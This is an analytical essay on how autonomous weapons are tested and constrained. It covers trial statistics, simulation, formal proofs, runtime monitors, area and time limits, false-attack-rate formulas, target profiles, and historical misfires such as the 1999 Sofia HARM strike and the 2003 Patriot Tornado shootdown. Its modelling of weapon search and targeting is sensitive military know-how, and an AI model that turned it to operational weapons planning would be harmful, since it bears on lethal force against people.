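It also fails if an important factor was never on the list. Suppose a recogniser mistakes a lorry carrying long pipes for a missile launcher, and nobody has thought about loads. If no lorry at the test range carried pipes, the testers could run a thousand error-free trials in each of the 1,024 combinations and still have no evidence about pipes. The commander's limits would keep such lorries away only by luck. The F-22's developers similarly overlooked the date line.

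An army benefits from testing a weapon in the valley where it intends to use it, because many factors it did not list will stay roughly constant, such as the soil, buildings and local vehicles. This benefit shrinks as the operating area grows or the tests age.

A deliberate search can find safety issues that earlier reviews missed. The Department of Defense describes a team that examined a drone flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. For each command in the system, the team considered what would happen if the controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it or kept it up for too long. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't show how many issues remain.

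People can also start using a weapon in ways its list doesn't cover. The GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was meant for static targets such as buildings, until aircrews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. They could judge for themselves whether the new technique was working. If a commander finds a new use for an autonomous weapon, somebody has to test whether the weapon works for that use.

### Simulation, live trials, proofs and monitoring

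Simulation makes 30,000 trials affordable and lets testers stage events too dangerous for a range. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, credits the Joint Simulation Environment with making it possible to test the F-35 adequately in scenarios with dense enemy threats. But 30,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 only inside the simulator. If the simulated camouflage netting does not look like real netting to the weapon's seeker, the figure may be worthless in the field.

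For this reason the Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It advises testers to check that live results match the simulated ones in their spread as well as their average. A simulator could reproduce a weapon's typical behaviour and still leave out rare extreme results.

Live trials use real sensors in real weather and test the whole weapon, including the interactions between its parts. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles, Cools and Maathuis (2024) give these interactions as one reason why nobody can fully assure the reliability of an autonomous weapon. But live trials are slow and expensive. Testers can save money by first running the software in a stand-in, such as a foam model aircraft, but it may not behave like the real weapon. They also cannot send a live weapon among real civilians. Colleagues can play the enemy, though a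 real opponent may do something they did not imagine. A few dozen live trials can expose a bad simulator or a common fault, but they provide almost no information about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

In formal verification, engineers write down a property the software must have, build a mathematical description of the software, and prove that the property holds in every state the description allows. They might prove, for instance, that the weapon never fires when its computed position is outside the operating area. Such a proof establishes the property more firmly than any number of trials could, because trials cover only a sample of the possible states.

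The proof covers only what the engineers wrote down. It does not show that the computed position is correct, so an enemy who feeds the weapon false satellite signals could make it fire outside the area without violating the proven property. Proving that a weapon attacks only tanks is much harder, because nobody has an exact mathematical definition of how a tank looks to a camera. The Department of Defense also says that formal methods can require too much computing for very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

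Formal proof is therefore better suited to enforcing limits than to recognising targets. The department recommends a related arrangement called runtime assurance, in which a separate safeguard monitors the complex software and intervenes when it is about to break a rule. If the safeguard has been validated, the department accepts weaker evidence about the complex software. This is reasonable for rules such as a boundary, a time limit or a maximum number of attacks. But the safeguard does not protect a lorry inside the boundary and within the time limit if the recogniser mistakes it for a launcher.

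Monitoring during use is supposed to catch failures that the other methods miss. The department expects autonomous systems to need tests after they enter service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. Systems in service operate in real conditions, and sometimes in far more of them than any test programme could provide.

How much anyone learns from monitoring depends on whether failures are noticed. A car company knows when one of its cars has crashed, but a loitering munition destroys itself and perhaps the evidence, and its operator may record a burnt-out vehicle as a success. An army could record the last images the seeker sent, inspect the site later or compare its records with reports from local people, but all of these are difficult in a war. Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has occurred, and by then it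 may have killed someone.

### Updates and retraining

The *n* in the 3/*n* rule counts trials of one version of the weapon, so strictly the count restarts at zero with each new version. Suppose a developer releases an update every month and can run 300 live trials a month. Even if no trial produces a failure, live testing of the current version cannot support a claimed failure rate below 1%, however many years the programme lasts.

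An update that corrects a fault probably makes the weapon better than the one that passed the earlier tests, but the size of the improvement is a guess. Butler and Finelli examined statistical models that predict a program's reliability from the record of its repairs. In one of their examples, removing the third bug cut the failure rate from 10.7% of inputs to 0.26%, but removing the fourth cut it only to 0.21%. Extrapolating from the third repair would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the fourth. Even if the models were right, they would not save much testing at very high reliability, because the last few bugs would take so long to appear.

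How much of the earlier test evidence still applies depends on what changed. If engineers have kept the display software separate from the targeting software, most of the targeting evidence should still apply after a display change. Retraining a neural network can adjust numbers throughout it, so engineers cannot easily identify a part that stayed the same. Shaya's radar network became worse at recognising some vehicles after training on new images of others.

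Testers can rerun the old tests on the new version, which is cheap in simulation. This will show whether a known fault has returned or the weapon now fails at something it used to do well, but it will not reveal a new fault in conditions the old tests never covered. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives rapid configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalise from particular results.

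A system that learns during use is in effect constantly updating itself, so the department warns that a test gives only a snapshot of it. It imagines an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross brown ground. Such a system may also lose what it learned about rare but important situations, because it spends most of its time in ordinary ones. Ilachinski (2017) concluded in *AI, Robots, and Swarms* that such systems need periodic retesting and recertification, at intervals that depend on what each one has experienced. Two weapons that were identical when built could therefore need separate tests.

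### Average and consistent performance

An average score can hide inconsistency on a single task as well as failures in unfamiliar conditions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 general-purpose AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When scored on whether they were right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

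Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a recogniser is less likely to be right several times in a row than once. If a weapon's recogniser is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will classify four objects in a row correctly about 89% of the time and twenty in a row only 54% of the time. A recogniser that always failed on the same 3% of objects would have the same average accuracy but would never be wrong about the rest, so testers need to report which objects a recogniser gets wrong as well as how often it is wrong.

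These results cannot give a failure rate for any weapon. Kelly and colleagues tested models that answer questions in words, while a weapon's recogniser may be a much smaller network that sorts radar or infrared images into a few classes. The sample is also biased, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The models would probably score higher on everyday easy questions.

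Some of the findings are still relevant to weapon sensors. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The same models can do advanced mathematics, so success at difficult problems is poor evidence that a system will be reliable at simple perception.

The scoring method could also transfer, but testers should rely more on variants of an image, because repeating an identical one would add little if the recogniser no longer learns. They could photograph one civilian lorry from several angles and in slightly different light, and count a success only if the recogniser was right every time. A loitering munition circling that lorry will view it from many angles, and a single error may be enough to start an attack.

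## Limits on operating area and time

Shortening a loitering munition's flight or confining it to a smaller area gives its target-recognition system fewer chances to make a mistake, because the system encounters fewer objects, such as lorries, and views each one for less time. These limits do not make the system itself more accurate. Commanders can impose them by choosing a weapon with a short flight time and sensors that cover a small area, or by entering a boundary or a stopping time before launch. They can also try to keep civilians out of the area while the weapon is active.

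### A narrow view and a short flight

HARM's limits come mostly from its design, which gives it a narrow view and about four and a half minutes of flight. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. Scharre points out that the two crews also know different things at launch. A HARM crew has a particular radar in mind, so they can consider whether it stands in a town, how close the nearest houses are, and whether destroying it justifies the likely harm. The missile can't detect any of this. A Harpy crew may know only that the enemy probably has radars somewhere in the region. They can judge whether attacking radars there is generally acceptable, but if one of six radars stands beside a clinic, they may approve an attack on it without knowing the clinic is there.

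The crews' information also goes out of date. A car at 60 km/h covers 4.5 km during a HARM's flight and 150 km during a Harpy's. To be confident that no car will reach the radar before the weapon does, a HARM crew needs to know about traffic within a few kilometres, while a Harpy crew would need to know about traffic across a whole region.

A missile can come down in the wrong place even after a short flight. The HARM missile follows a radar's signal, and early versions could go astray if the enemy switched the radar off. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, this often prevented NATO from using them in the 1999 Kosovo war, because radars were near places such as schools and hospitals.

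In April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a HARM in self-defence at a Yugoslav radar near the Bulgarian border (Los Angeles Times, *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*). The missile destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, about 40 miles beyond the border, apparently without injuring anyone (CBS News, *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*). A British minister told Parliament that June that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria during the war, and that NATO had admitted firing five of them in error (Hansard, 1999). The crew near the border had a specific radar in mind, as HARM requires, but the missile still landed in another country.

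### Geographic boundaries

Later versions of HARM carry a satellite navigation receiver and an inertial unit, which tracks the missile's position by measuring its movements. If the radar goes silent, the missile can keep flying towards the radar's last known position. Operators can also mark areas on the map. *HARM Upgrade Live Fire Success*, from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), describes impact zones, where the missile should come down, and "zones of exclusion", where its seeker may not search.

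In one live firing, the missile identified a target outside its impact zone, switched to another inside it, and came down within the zone. *New capability for HARM missile tests successfully* (Tomkins, 2015) describes a similar test by the US Air Force and the manufacturer, Raytheon. An F-16 fired an upgraded HARM at a transmitter outside an exclusion zone while a similar transmitter inside the zone acted as a lure. The missile ignored the lure and hit its target. Both tests show that a boundary can keep a missile from homing on a signal its seeker has found, but each was a single staged shot, reported by organisations with an interest in its success.

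A geographic boundary works only if the weapon can determine its own position. HARM's successor, the AARGM, uses impact and avoidance zones to reduce the risk of hitting its own side. DOT&E's *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program* reports that tests of a software upgrade revealed anomalies in the guidance and navigation computer. Two of the eight missiles fired hit nothing of tactical significance. The programme office made corrections, but the Navy put the software into service in July 2017 without firing more missiles to check them. The details of the two misses are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether either missile left its zone. A longer-range version builds on the same software, and DOT&E's *AARGM-ER* reports that there is too little data for even a preliminary assessment of that missile.

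An enemy can also jam satellite signals, which leaves the weapon dependent on its inertial unit, where small errors build up over time. If the error grows by 1 km an hour, it reaches 75 metres during a HARM's flight and 2.5 km during a Harpy's. A commander can allow for this by drawing the boundary well inside the safe area, but in a square 10 km on each side, a margin of 2.5 km along every edge reduces the usable area from 100 square km to 25.

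Even perfect navigation will not correct a mistake on the map. In a contractor's briefing on the AARGM missile, published by the American defence industry association NDIA, planners set the zones before the flight. If a field hospital moves after that, the missile will stay outside the boundary around the old site and may attack beside the new one. Planners also have to allow for blast and fragments, which can cross a boundary even when the missile stays outside it.

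### Time limits and self-deactivation

A time limit protects against changes that a geographic boundary cannot, such as friendly troops advancing into the area or a ceasefire beginning. Fuel also limits how long a weapon can operate, but it often lasts much longer than the commander would want the weapon to operate.

If a weapon searches new ground at a constant speed, limiting its search time also limits the area it searches, which is the width of the sensor's view multiplied by speed and time. A munition travelling at 120 km/h with a sensor view 500 metres wide searches 60 square km in an hour and 20 square km in 20 minutes.

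When a munition circles one place, the area it covers stops growing but traffic keeps arriving, so the chance of a mistaken attack rises with time. Suppose it watches a road where 60 civilian vehicles pass each hour, and the munition has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking each by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 3% in half an hour and 14% in two and a half hours.

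Equipment also has more time to break on a long flight. In the AARGM tests, the missile system had seven serious failures in 234 flight hours, or about one every 33 hours. The Navy required no more than one every 72 hours. At the observed rate, the chance of a serious failure would be about 0.2% in a 4.5-minute flight and 7% in a 2.5-hour flight. Both figures are probably too low for a missile in free flight, because most of the hours came from missiles that stayed attached to aircraft, and two of the eight missiles the Navy fired were unsuccessful.

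When its time limit expires, a flying weapon that hasn't struck a target still has a warhead and has to come down somewhere. Designers can make it return, dive into ground that the commander believes is empty, or explode in the air. Each option relies on some part still working, and the last two can hurt people on the ground.

Mines can stay in place for years, so they need a way to become harmless without an operator. A self-destruct mechanism blows the mine up when a timer expires. A self-deactivating mine can no longer fire once an essential part, usually the battery, runs out for good. Self-deactivation is generally safer, because a battery will run down eventually, while a broken timer can leave a mine live. But deactivated mines still contain explosive, and nobody can tell them from live ones by looking. If 99% of 10,000 mines deactivate on time, 100 are still live.

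### Keeping civilians away

One measure that Boulanin and colleagues list is excluding civilians from the area during an operation. This can work well on a fenced test range or around a warship far out at sea. It is much harder in a town, where some people will not hear the warning, some will not believe it, and others will be too ill or frightened to leave.

Warnings can also fail to reach the people they are meant for. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an Iranian fighter and sent it radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots could not receive. The cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People decided to fire, but an autonomous air defence weapon that treated silence as a sign of hostility would have had the same problem.

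An exclusion zone can make a mistaken attack on civilians more likely. A commander who believes the area is empty may allow the weapon to attack anything that moves there, which leaves nothing to protect a family that returns early to feed its animals.

Civilians may also arrive between launch and impact. U.S. Naval Institute (1992) noted that a cruise missile in flight "cannot be recalled" and cannot use a pilot's judgement to refine its aim. Even a person watching the weapon may see them too late. On 12 April 1999 a NATO crew was guiding a bomb by camera towards a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that a passenger train came into view less than a second before impact. Amnesty International (2021) puts the number of civilians killed at 12 and cites the attack in arguing that NATO seriously violated the laws of war. Whether or not Clark's account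 is accurate, a link to the weapon is little help when civilians arrive in the last second. The crew would have needed to know the train timetable or have somebody watching the line further up.

### How the chance of a false attack grows with area

The false attack rate, *a*, is the expected number of attacks on invalid targets per unit of area searched. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques 2002) calculates it as the number of objects per square km that the weapon could mistake for targets, multiplied by the chance that it attacks each one it meets. If there are two such objects per square km and the weapon attacks one in 200 of them, *a* is 0.01 per square km.

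Suppose the weapon searches an area *A*, and false attacks occur independently and at the same average rate everywhere. Divide the area into *n* small pieces. The chance of no false attack in one piece is about 1 − *aA*/*n*, and the chance of none in any piece is (1 − *aA*/*n*)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches exp(−*aA*), so the chance of at least one false attack is

1 − exp(−*aA*).

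With *a* = 0.01 per square km, the chance is about 10% for an area of 10 square km, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. To keep it below 5%, a commander could allow the weapon only about 5 square km.

Testers can use the same formula to work out how much ground they need to search. They would have to cover about 300 square km without a false attack to show with 95% confidence that *a* is below 0.01, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule. The ground also has to resemble the place where the weapon will be used. Jacques points out that a weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will have a much lower false attack rate than one looking for a command van around a motorway junction. A rate measured in the desert may therefore be a poor guide to the rate at the junction, even with the same sensor and software.

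Because only the product *aA* matters, underestimating *a* by a factor of ten has the same effect as making the area ten times larger. If the true rate were 0.1, an area of 10 square km would give a 63% chance of a false attack. An error of this size is quite possible with recognisers that lose most of their accuracy in unfamiliar scenes.

The assumption of an even rate can also mislead, because confusable objects often cluster. If nearly all the lorries in 100 square km of desert are at one truck stop, the risk depends almost entirely on whether the operating area includes that truck stop, however large or small the area is. Commanders therefore need to know what an area contains as well as its size.

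### When the weapon has only one warhead

A single-use munition that attacks a tractor cannot go on to attack the missile launcher it was looking for. Jacques therefore calculated the chance that such a munition reaches its target before a false attack uses it up. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the munition may have searched any amount of ground, from none to *A*, before reaching it. Averaging exp(−*ax*) over all those amounts *x* gives

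(1 − exp(−*aA*)) / (*aA*).

The munition still has to recognise the target and destroy it. Jacques assumed an area of 50 square km and an 80% chance that an attack destroys the target. If the chance of recognising the target is also 80%, the overall chance of success is 62% at a false attack rate of 0.001, 50% at 0.01 and 13% at 0.1. So even a commander who cares only about destroying the target has a reason to limit false attacks.

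Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, also worked out the chance that the one warhead goes to a false target. Let *r* be the chance that the weapon recognises the real target when it meets it. Then

P(attack on target) = *r* (1 − exp(−*aA*)) / (*aA*)

P(false attack) = 1 − P(attack on target) − (1 − *r*) exp(−*aA*).

The last term is the chance that the weapon passes over the target without recognising it and finishes its search without attacking anything. With *a* = 0.01, *A* = 100 and *r* = 0.8, the weapon attacks the target 51% of the time, makes a false attack 42% of the time and attacks nothing 7% of the time. The chance of a false attack is below the 63% from the simpler formula because the weapon sometimes uses its warhead on the real target first. If the target has already left, the chance of a false attack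 rises to 63%. Out-of-date intelligence therefore puts civilians at greater risk even when the weapon and the area stay the same.

These equations also show the disadvantage of a smaller area. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in a region of 100 square km, and the commander lets one munition search only part of it. With *r* still at 0.8, the chances are as follows.

| Area the munition may search | Attacks target (*a* = 0.01) | False attack (*a* = 0.01) | Attacks target (*a* = 0.001) | False attack (*a* = 0.001) |
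|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 square km | 8% | 9% | 8% | 1% |
| 50 square km | 31% | 32% | 39% | 4% |
| 100 square km | 51% | 42% | 76% | 6% |

At the higher false attack rate, a munition limited to searching 10 square km is slightly more likely to attack something else than to attack the launcher, which is probably outside that area. If the commander can reduce the rate to 0.001, doing so is far better than shrinking the area, because the munition can then search the whole region with only a 6% chance of a false attack.

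A limit on each munition does not limit the total harm if the army launches more of them. Ten munitions that each searched a different 10 square km would attack the launcher 76% of the time at the higher rate. But if nobody recalled the others after a hit, they would make 0.9 false attacks on average, compared with 0.4 for one munition searching the whole region.

A smaller area reduces the chance of success much less when the commander knows roughly where the target is. Kish and colleagues consider a munition that searches outwards from the target's approximate position. The outer ground is the least likely to contain the target, so excluding it lowers the chance of success only a little. Having many real targets in the area also helps. Jacques found that success then depends much less on the false attack rate.

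Designers can reduce false attacks by requiring stronger evidence before the weapon attacks. In one example from Kish and colleagues, a munition would meet about 25 objects it could mistake for the target if it completed its search. The setting that gave the best chance of attacking the target, 53.5%, also gave a 32% chance of a false attack. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20% reduced the chance of attacking the target to 48.3%, which seems a small loss.

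They also let the software change its standard of evidence during the flight. With no cap on false attacks, the best way to hit the target was to lower the standard steadily, ending in what they call a "go for broke" tactic. When a munition is about to run out of time, attacking a doubtful object does little to reduce its chance of hitting the real target, but it could kill people in that object. With tighter caps, the best standard varied less. Changing the standard in flight improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4% in this example, so a commander would give up little by insisting on a fixed one.

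Two munitions could also confirm each other's findings before attacking. In Jacques's simulations at a false attack rate of 0.05, this raised the chance of success from 20% to 49% with a warhead that destroys its target 80% of the time. At a rate of 0.005, it reduced the chance of success from 72% to 70% because the second munition sometimes failed to recognise a real target. The benefit also depends on the two munitions making different mistakes. In another of Jacques's examples, a munition mistakes 10% of non-targets for targets on average, but 14.5% of those that another munition has already mistaken for targets, because some types of object are easier to confuse with targets than others.

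### When the target moves

A commander often wants a larger area because the target will move after it is last seen. A ship moving at 30 knots for half an hour may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last reported position, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles (π × 15²). After an hour, the radius is 30 nautical miles and the area is four times as large. If the commander allowed the weapon to search only 100 square nautical miles of the original circle, and the ship was equally likely to be anywhere in that circle, the chance that the ship was inside the search area would be about one in seven.

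The whole circle covers about 2,400 square km, far more than the areas in the earlier examples. To keep the chance of a false attack below 5%, a weapon that searched all of it would have to average no more than one false attack per 47,000 square km. That may be possible in empty ocean, but it would be hard near a fishing fleet or a shipping lane.

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which it developed in the late 1970s. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), which draws largely on the naval historian Norman Friedman, explains that no sensor on a ship could find and identify targets at the ranges the Navy wanted. The Navy therefore combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders, and sent them to the ship or submarine that would fire. By the time the system entered service, the delay was usually less than an hour, down from several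 hours.

The missile then needed about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles to the area at roughly 480 knots. If the report was an hour old at launch, a 30-knot ship could have moved 45 nautical miles in any direction by the time the missile arrived, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 6,400 square nautical miles. The Navy could narrow this down by estimating the ship's course and speed, but a captain who expected an attack could turn.

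Operators launched the missile in the target's general direction, and it began a winding search some distance before the expected position. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, it listened for enemy radar signals and used its own radar to lock on to a ship. The search used so much fuel that it cut the missile's range from about 450 nautical miles in a straight line to about 250, according to Naval Gazing. The Navy gave up about 200 nautical miles of range because it did not know exactly where the target would be.

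The missile also had to avoid attacking the first ship it found. Its receiver could detect the kind of radar the target carried, but only if that radar was on. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a 1981 report by the US Congress's auditors, described the Navy's ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon as seriously limited. Ship identification was especially weak. The report also criticised the tests for using a structured environment and depending heavily on the scenario.

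Naval Gazing gives the results of one simulation from the 1980s. Of 139 missiles, 17 (12%) hit the intended ship, compared with the 90% the Navy had wanted. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship. The results don't show how many neutral ships were nearby, and the proportion could have been much higher in busier waters. Defenders of the weapon could reasonably reply that half the missiles hit an enemy ship, and that the threat of attack from beyond the horizon would have disrupted Soviet operations.

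The Navy could have reduced the search area by firing from closer. An article from the Naval Submarine League suggests that without outside information about targets, the missile was usable only at ranges under 50 miles. If these are nautical miles, the flight would take about six minutes. A 30-knot ship could move only about three nautical miles in that time, so it would be somewhere within an area of around 30 square nautical miles. But firing from this range would have brought the submarine much nearer its targets and left most of the missile's range unused.

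Fresher information also shrinks the area, and halving the delay cuts it to a quarter. The Soviet navy used aircraft to find targets and send updates to its missiles in flight. American submarine doctrine ruled this out because it put stealth first. The US Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1994, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, and converted the missiles to attack targets on land, such as buildings, which don't move. In 2017 it began planning a new anti-ship version, for which DOT&E wanted 16 test flights.

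Commanders have the strongest reason to allow wider searches when an enemy can cut communications. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan, because jamming could cut off contact with them. A weapon sent after a moving ship would then receive no updates on the ship's position after launch. Its commander would have to let it search everywhere the ship could have gone, or accept that it would often fail to find the ship.

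## Limits on the types of target

A commander who has to let a weapon search a wide area can still restrict what it may attack. A missile that searches 2,400 square km of sea is less dangerous to fishing boats if it attacks only ships that emit a particular naval radar signal. The target profile sets this kind of limit. It is the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal or a vehicle's shape. How well the limit works depends on how closely the pattern fits the things the commander wants to destroy, and on what else in the area fits it.

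### From a military category to a sensor pattern

Commanders think in categories such as enemy tanks or air defence radars, but sensors measure physical quantities. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals. To build a target profile, engineers look for measurements that members of a category share and few other things have. A landmine's profile may be just a force above 10 kg, an example from Kayser and Pletsch's *Increasing complexity* (2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. A radar-homing weapon compares the signals it receives with a stored library. A weapon with a camera may use a vehicle's outline or a neural network trained on photographs.

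Sensors cannot measure everything that defines a category of target. A camera, for example, cannot measure whether a tank belongs to the enemy. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so a weapon that recognised T-72s perfectly could attack either side's. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge from their own side, but most ground vehicles do not, so commanders usually have to keep the weapon away from their own troops.

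The Sensor Fused Weapon, an American bomb first used in combat in Iraq in 2003, has a fairly crude target profile. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons. The bomb scatters 40 small warheads, each with an infrared sensor that reacts to the heat of a vehicle. A later version added a laser that measures the object's height. A tank fits this profile, but so might a bus with a warm engine. But a crew can foresee that the weapon might hit a bus, and avoid this by dropping it only where they have good reason to expect no buses.

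Brimstone, a British missile in service since 2005, is more selective. It carries a radar with a wavelength of a few millimetres, short enough to pick out some of a vehicle's structure, and its software compares the reflection with stored patterns to separate tanks from cars and buses. The crew can set the missile to start searching only after it has passed a certain point, and to destroy itself if it finds no match. These features suited an attack on a column of tanks in open country, but in Afghanistan British crews had to be sure of each target, so the manufacturer added a laser seeker that let them mark the vehicle they wanted to hit.

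### How five kinds of target compare

| Target | What the sensor can match | Civilian objects that share it | How much depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile or shell | Speed and path | Almost none | Little |
| Air defence radar | Frequency and pulse pattern | Few | Little about the radar itself, more about what is beside it |
| Warship | Size, outline, heat, radar signals | Merchant ships share some of these | A moderate amount, especially in busy waters |
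| Armoured vehicle | Shape, heat, radar reflection | Buses, tractors and diggers can look similar | A moderate amount, especially in towns |
| Person | Heat, outline, movement | Every civilian | Nearly everything |

Even a target profile for incoming missiles, the easiest case, can be too broad. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an anti-radar missile. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria covered the many anti-radar missiles in use worldwide. It concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

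Air defence radars emit different signals from weather or airport radars. Ships' navigation radars are much less distinctive, since warships and merchant ships can carry the same commercial models. A warship that switches off its military radars and leaves its commercial one running may resemble a freighter to a weapon that relies on radio signals alone.

The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), in service since 2018, is designed to find a particular ship within a group, even if jamming has cut off updates from outside. It combines a receiver for radar signals with an infrared camera that compares a ship's image with stored ones. In a 2013 test off California, a bomber launched one towards three ships. The crew directed it at first, but it flew the second half without contact and hit one of the three, an uncrewed freighter. The developers call the missile semi-autonomous because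 people choose the target before launch. That description is accurate only if the missile can distinguish the chosen ship from its neighbours, which is harder than distinguishing a warship from a fishing boat.

Context matters more when an object becomes a target only because of what someone is doing with it. International humanitarian law (IHL) treats tanks, warships and military radars as military objectives by nature. Other objects, such as a bridge or a bus, become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against the first group. The ICRC wants to make this practice a rule. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before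 the weapon strikes. The bus's profile does not change, because its shape and heat stay the same.

Such a rule would exclude many of the targets whose status changes most easily. It would also stop an army from using autonomous weapons against civilian lorries carrying ammunition, even when destroying them would be lawful and valuable.

### The same recogniser in two places

Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles as tanks. In an area with 5 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it will flag an average of 4.75 tanks (0.95 × 5) and 5 other vehicles (0.01 × 500), so about 51% of its detections will be wrong. Its manufacturer could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99%, because it classifies almost 99% of the 505 vehicles correctly.

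Now put the recogniser in an area with 5 tanks and only 10 other vehicles. It still flags 4.75 tanks on average, but only 0.1 other vehicles, and about 2% of its detections are wrong. In general, with *T* tanks and *N* other vehicles, a recogniser that finds a share *d* of the tanks and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others will have

share of detections that are wrong = *fN* / (*dT* + *fN*).

A commander could use this formula to set limits. To keep wrong detections below 10% with this recogniser and 5 tanks, the area may contain no more than 52 other vehicles. If it contains 500, engineers would have to reduce the rate of wrong flags from 1% to about 0.1% to stay below 10%.

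The formula also requires the number of tanks, which the commander may not know. If all five tanks have left, every detection is wrong. Having more tanks present lowers the percentage of wrong detections but doesn't make anyone safer. With 50 tanks and 500 other vehicles, under 10% of detections are wrong, but the weapon still identifies five of the other vehicles as tanks.

The rate of wrong flags can change with the surroundings. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that target recognition performance fell rapidly in clutter and bad weather. Recognisers have improved since then, but Shaya's network still lost most of its accuracy in new, cluttered scenes. If the rate of wrong flags rose from 1% to 5% in a town with 500 other vehicles, the weapon would flag 25 of them, and 84% of its detections would be wrong.

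An order to attack only tanks can protect civilians well in a desert but badly in a town, even with the same weapon and software. A commander therefore has to choose the target limit and the operating area together. Traffic counts or recent drone footage may be as useful for this as test results for the target-recognition software.

### What a profile leaves out

Even a weapon that always distinguished tanks from buses would attack some tanks it should not. A crew that wants to surrender may stop, open the hatches and raise their hands, but the tank keeps its shape and most of its heat. The crew may also be too badly wounded to fight or get out.

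Some armies use the M113, a tracked armoured carrier, both as a troop carrier in battle and as an ambulance. IHL protects the ambulance. A painted red cross barely changes the vehicle's radar reflection, so a weapon with only a radar seeker could attack either version. An army might also use ordinary armoured carriers to evacuate civilians from a flooded town.

Under the law, an object is a military objective only if destroying it also offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, which no sensor can measure directly. A tank that broke down three weeks ago and has since lost its engine and gun may no longer meet this condition. A commander may also want to spare a working tank, perhaps because a reconnaissance drone can follow it to the rest of its battalion.

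Better sensors could help with part of this. A camera might detect a red cross or raised hands, and software could then make the weapon break off its attack. But a camera cannot detect a commander's plan for next week. A short time limit is often more practical, because the situation has less time to change after launch.

### The cost of narrow and broad profiles

Engineers can narrow a profile by requiring a closer match. Suppose this cuts the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged as tanks from 1% to 0.1%, but cuts the share of tanks found from 95% to 80%. Among 5 tanks and 500 other vehicles, the weapon would flag 4 tanks and 0.5 other vehicles on average, so about 11% of its detections would be wrong. The army would miss an extra 0.75 tanks and avoid 4.5 wrong detections. Most commanders would probably accept that, though perhaps not if the missed tank were about to overrun their infantry.

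The loss grows when an enemy learns what the profile contains. In Libya in 2011, government forces facing NATO air attacks increasingly left their tanks behind and moved in pickup trucks like those of the rebels. A weapon limited to tanks would have found fewer of these forces over time. Adding pickup trucks to the profile would have exposed the rebels, whom NATO did not want to hit, and farmers with similar trucks to attack.

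An enemy can also create a false match. During the Falklands War in 1982, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British naval group. The warships released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar. The missiles apparently turned away from the chaff's false echoes and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a requisitioned container ship carrying helicopters and supplies. Twelve people died. The ship was a lawful target because of its cargo, but the missiles would have locked on to a large merchant ship with an innocent cargo just as readily.

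A weapon needs broader target profiles and more complex recognition to keep finding targets that change their appearance or behaviour. The Mini Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, has a camera as well as a radar receiver, and the camera could help it find a radar that has stopped transmitting. Kayser and Pletsch report that a person watching the video approves each attack, although the manufacturer also advertises a fully autonomous mode.

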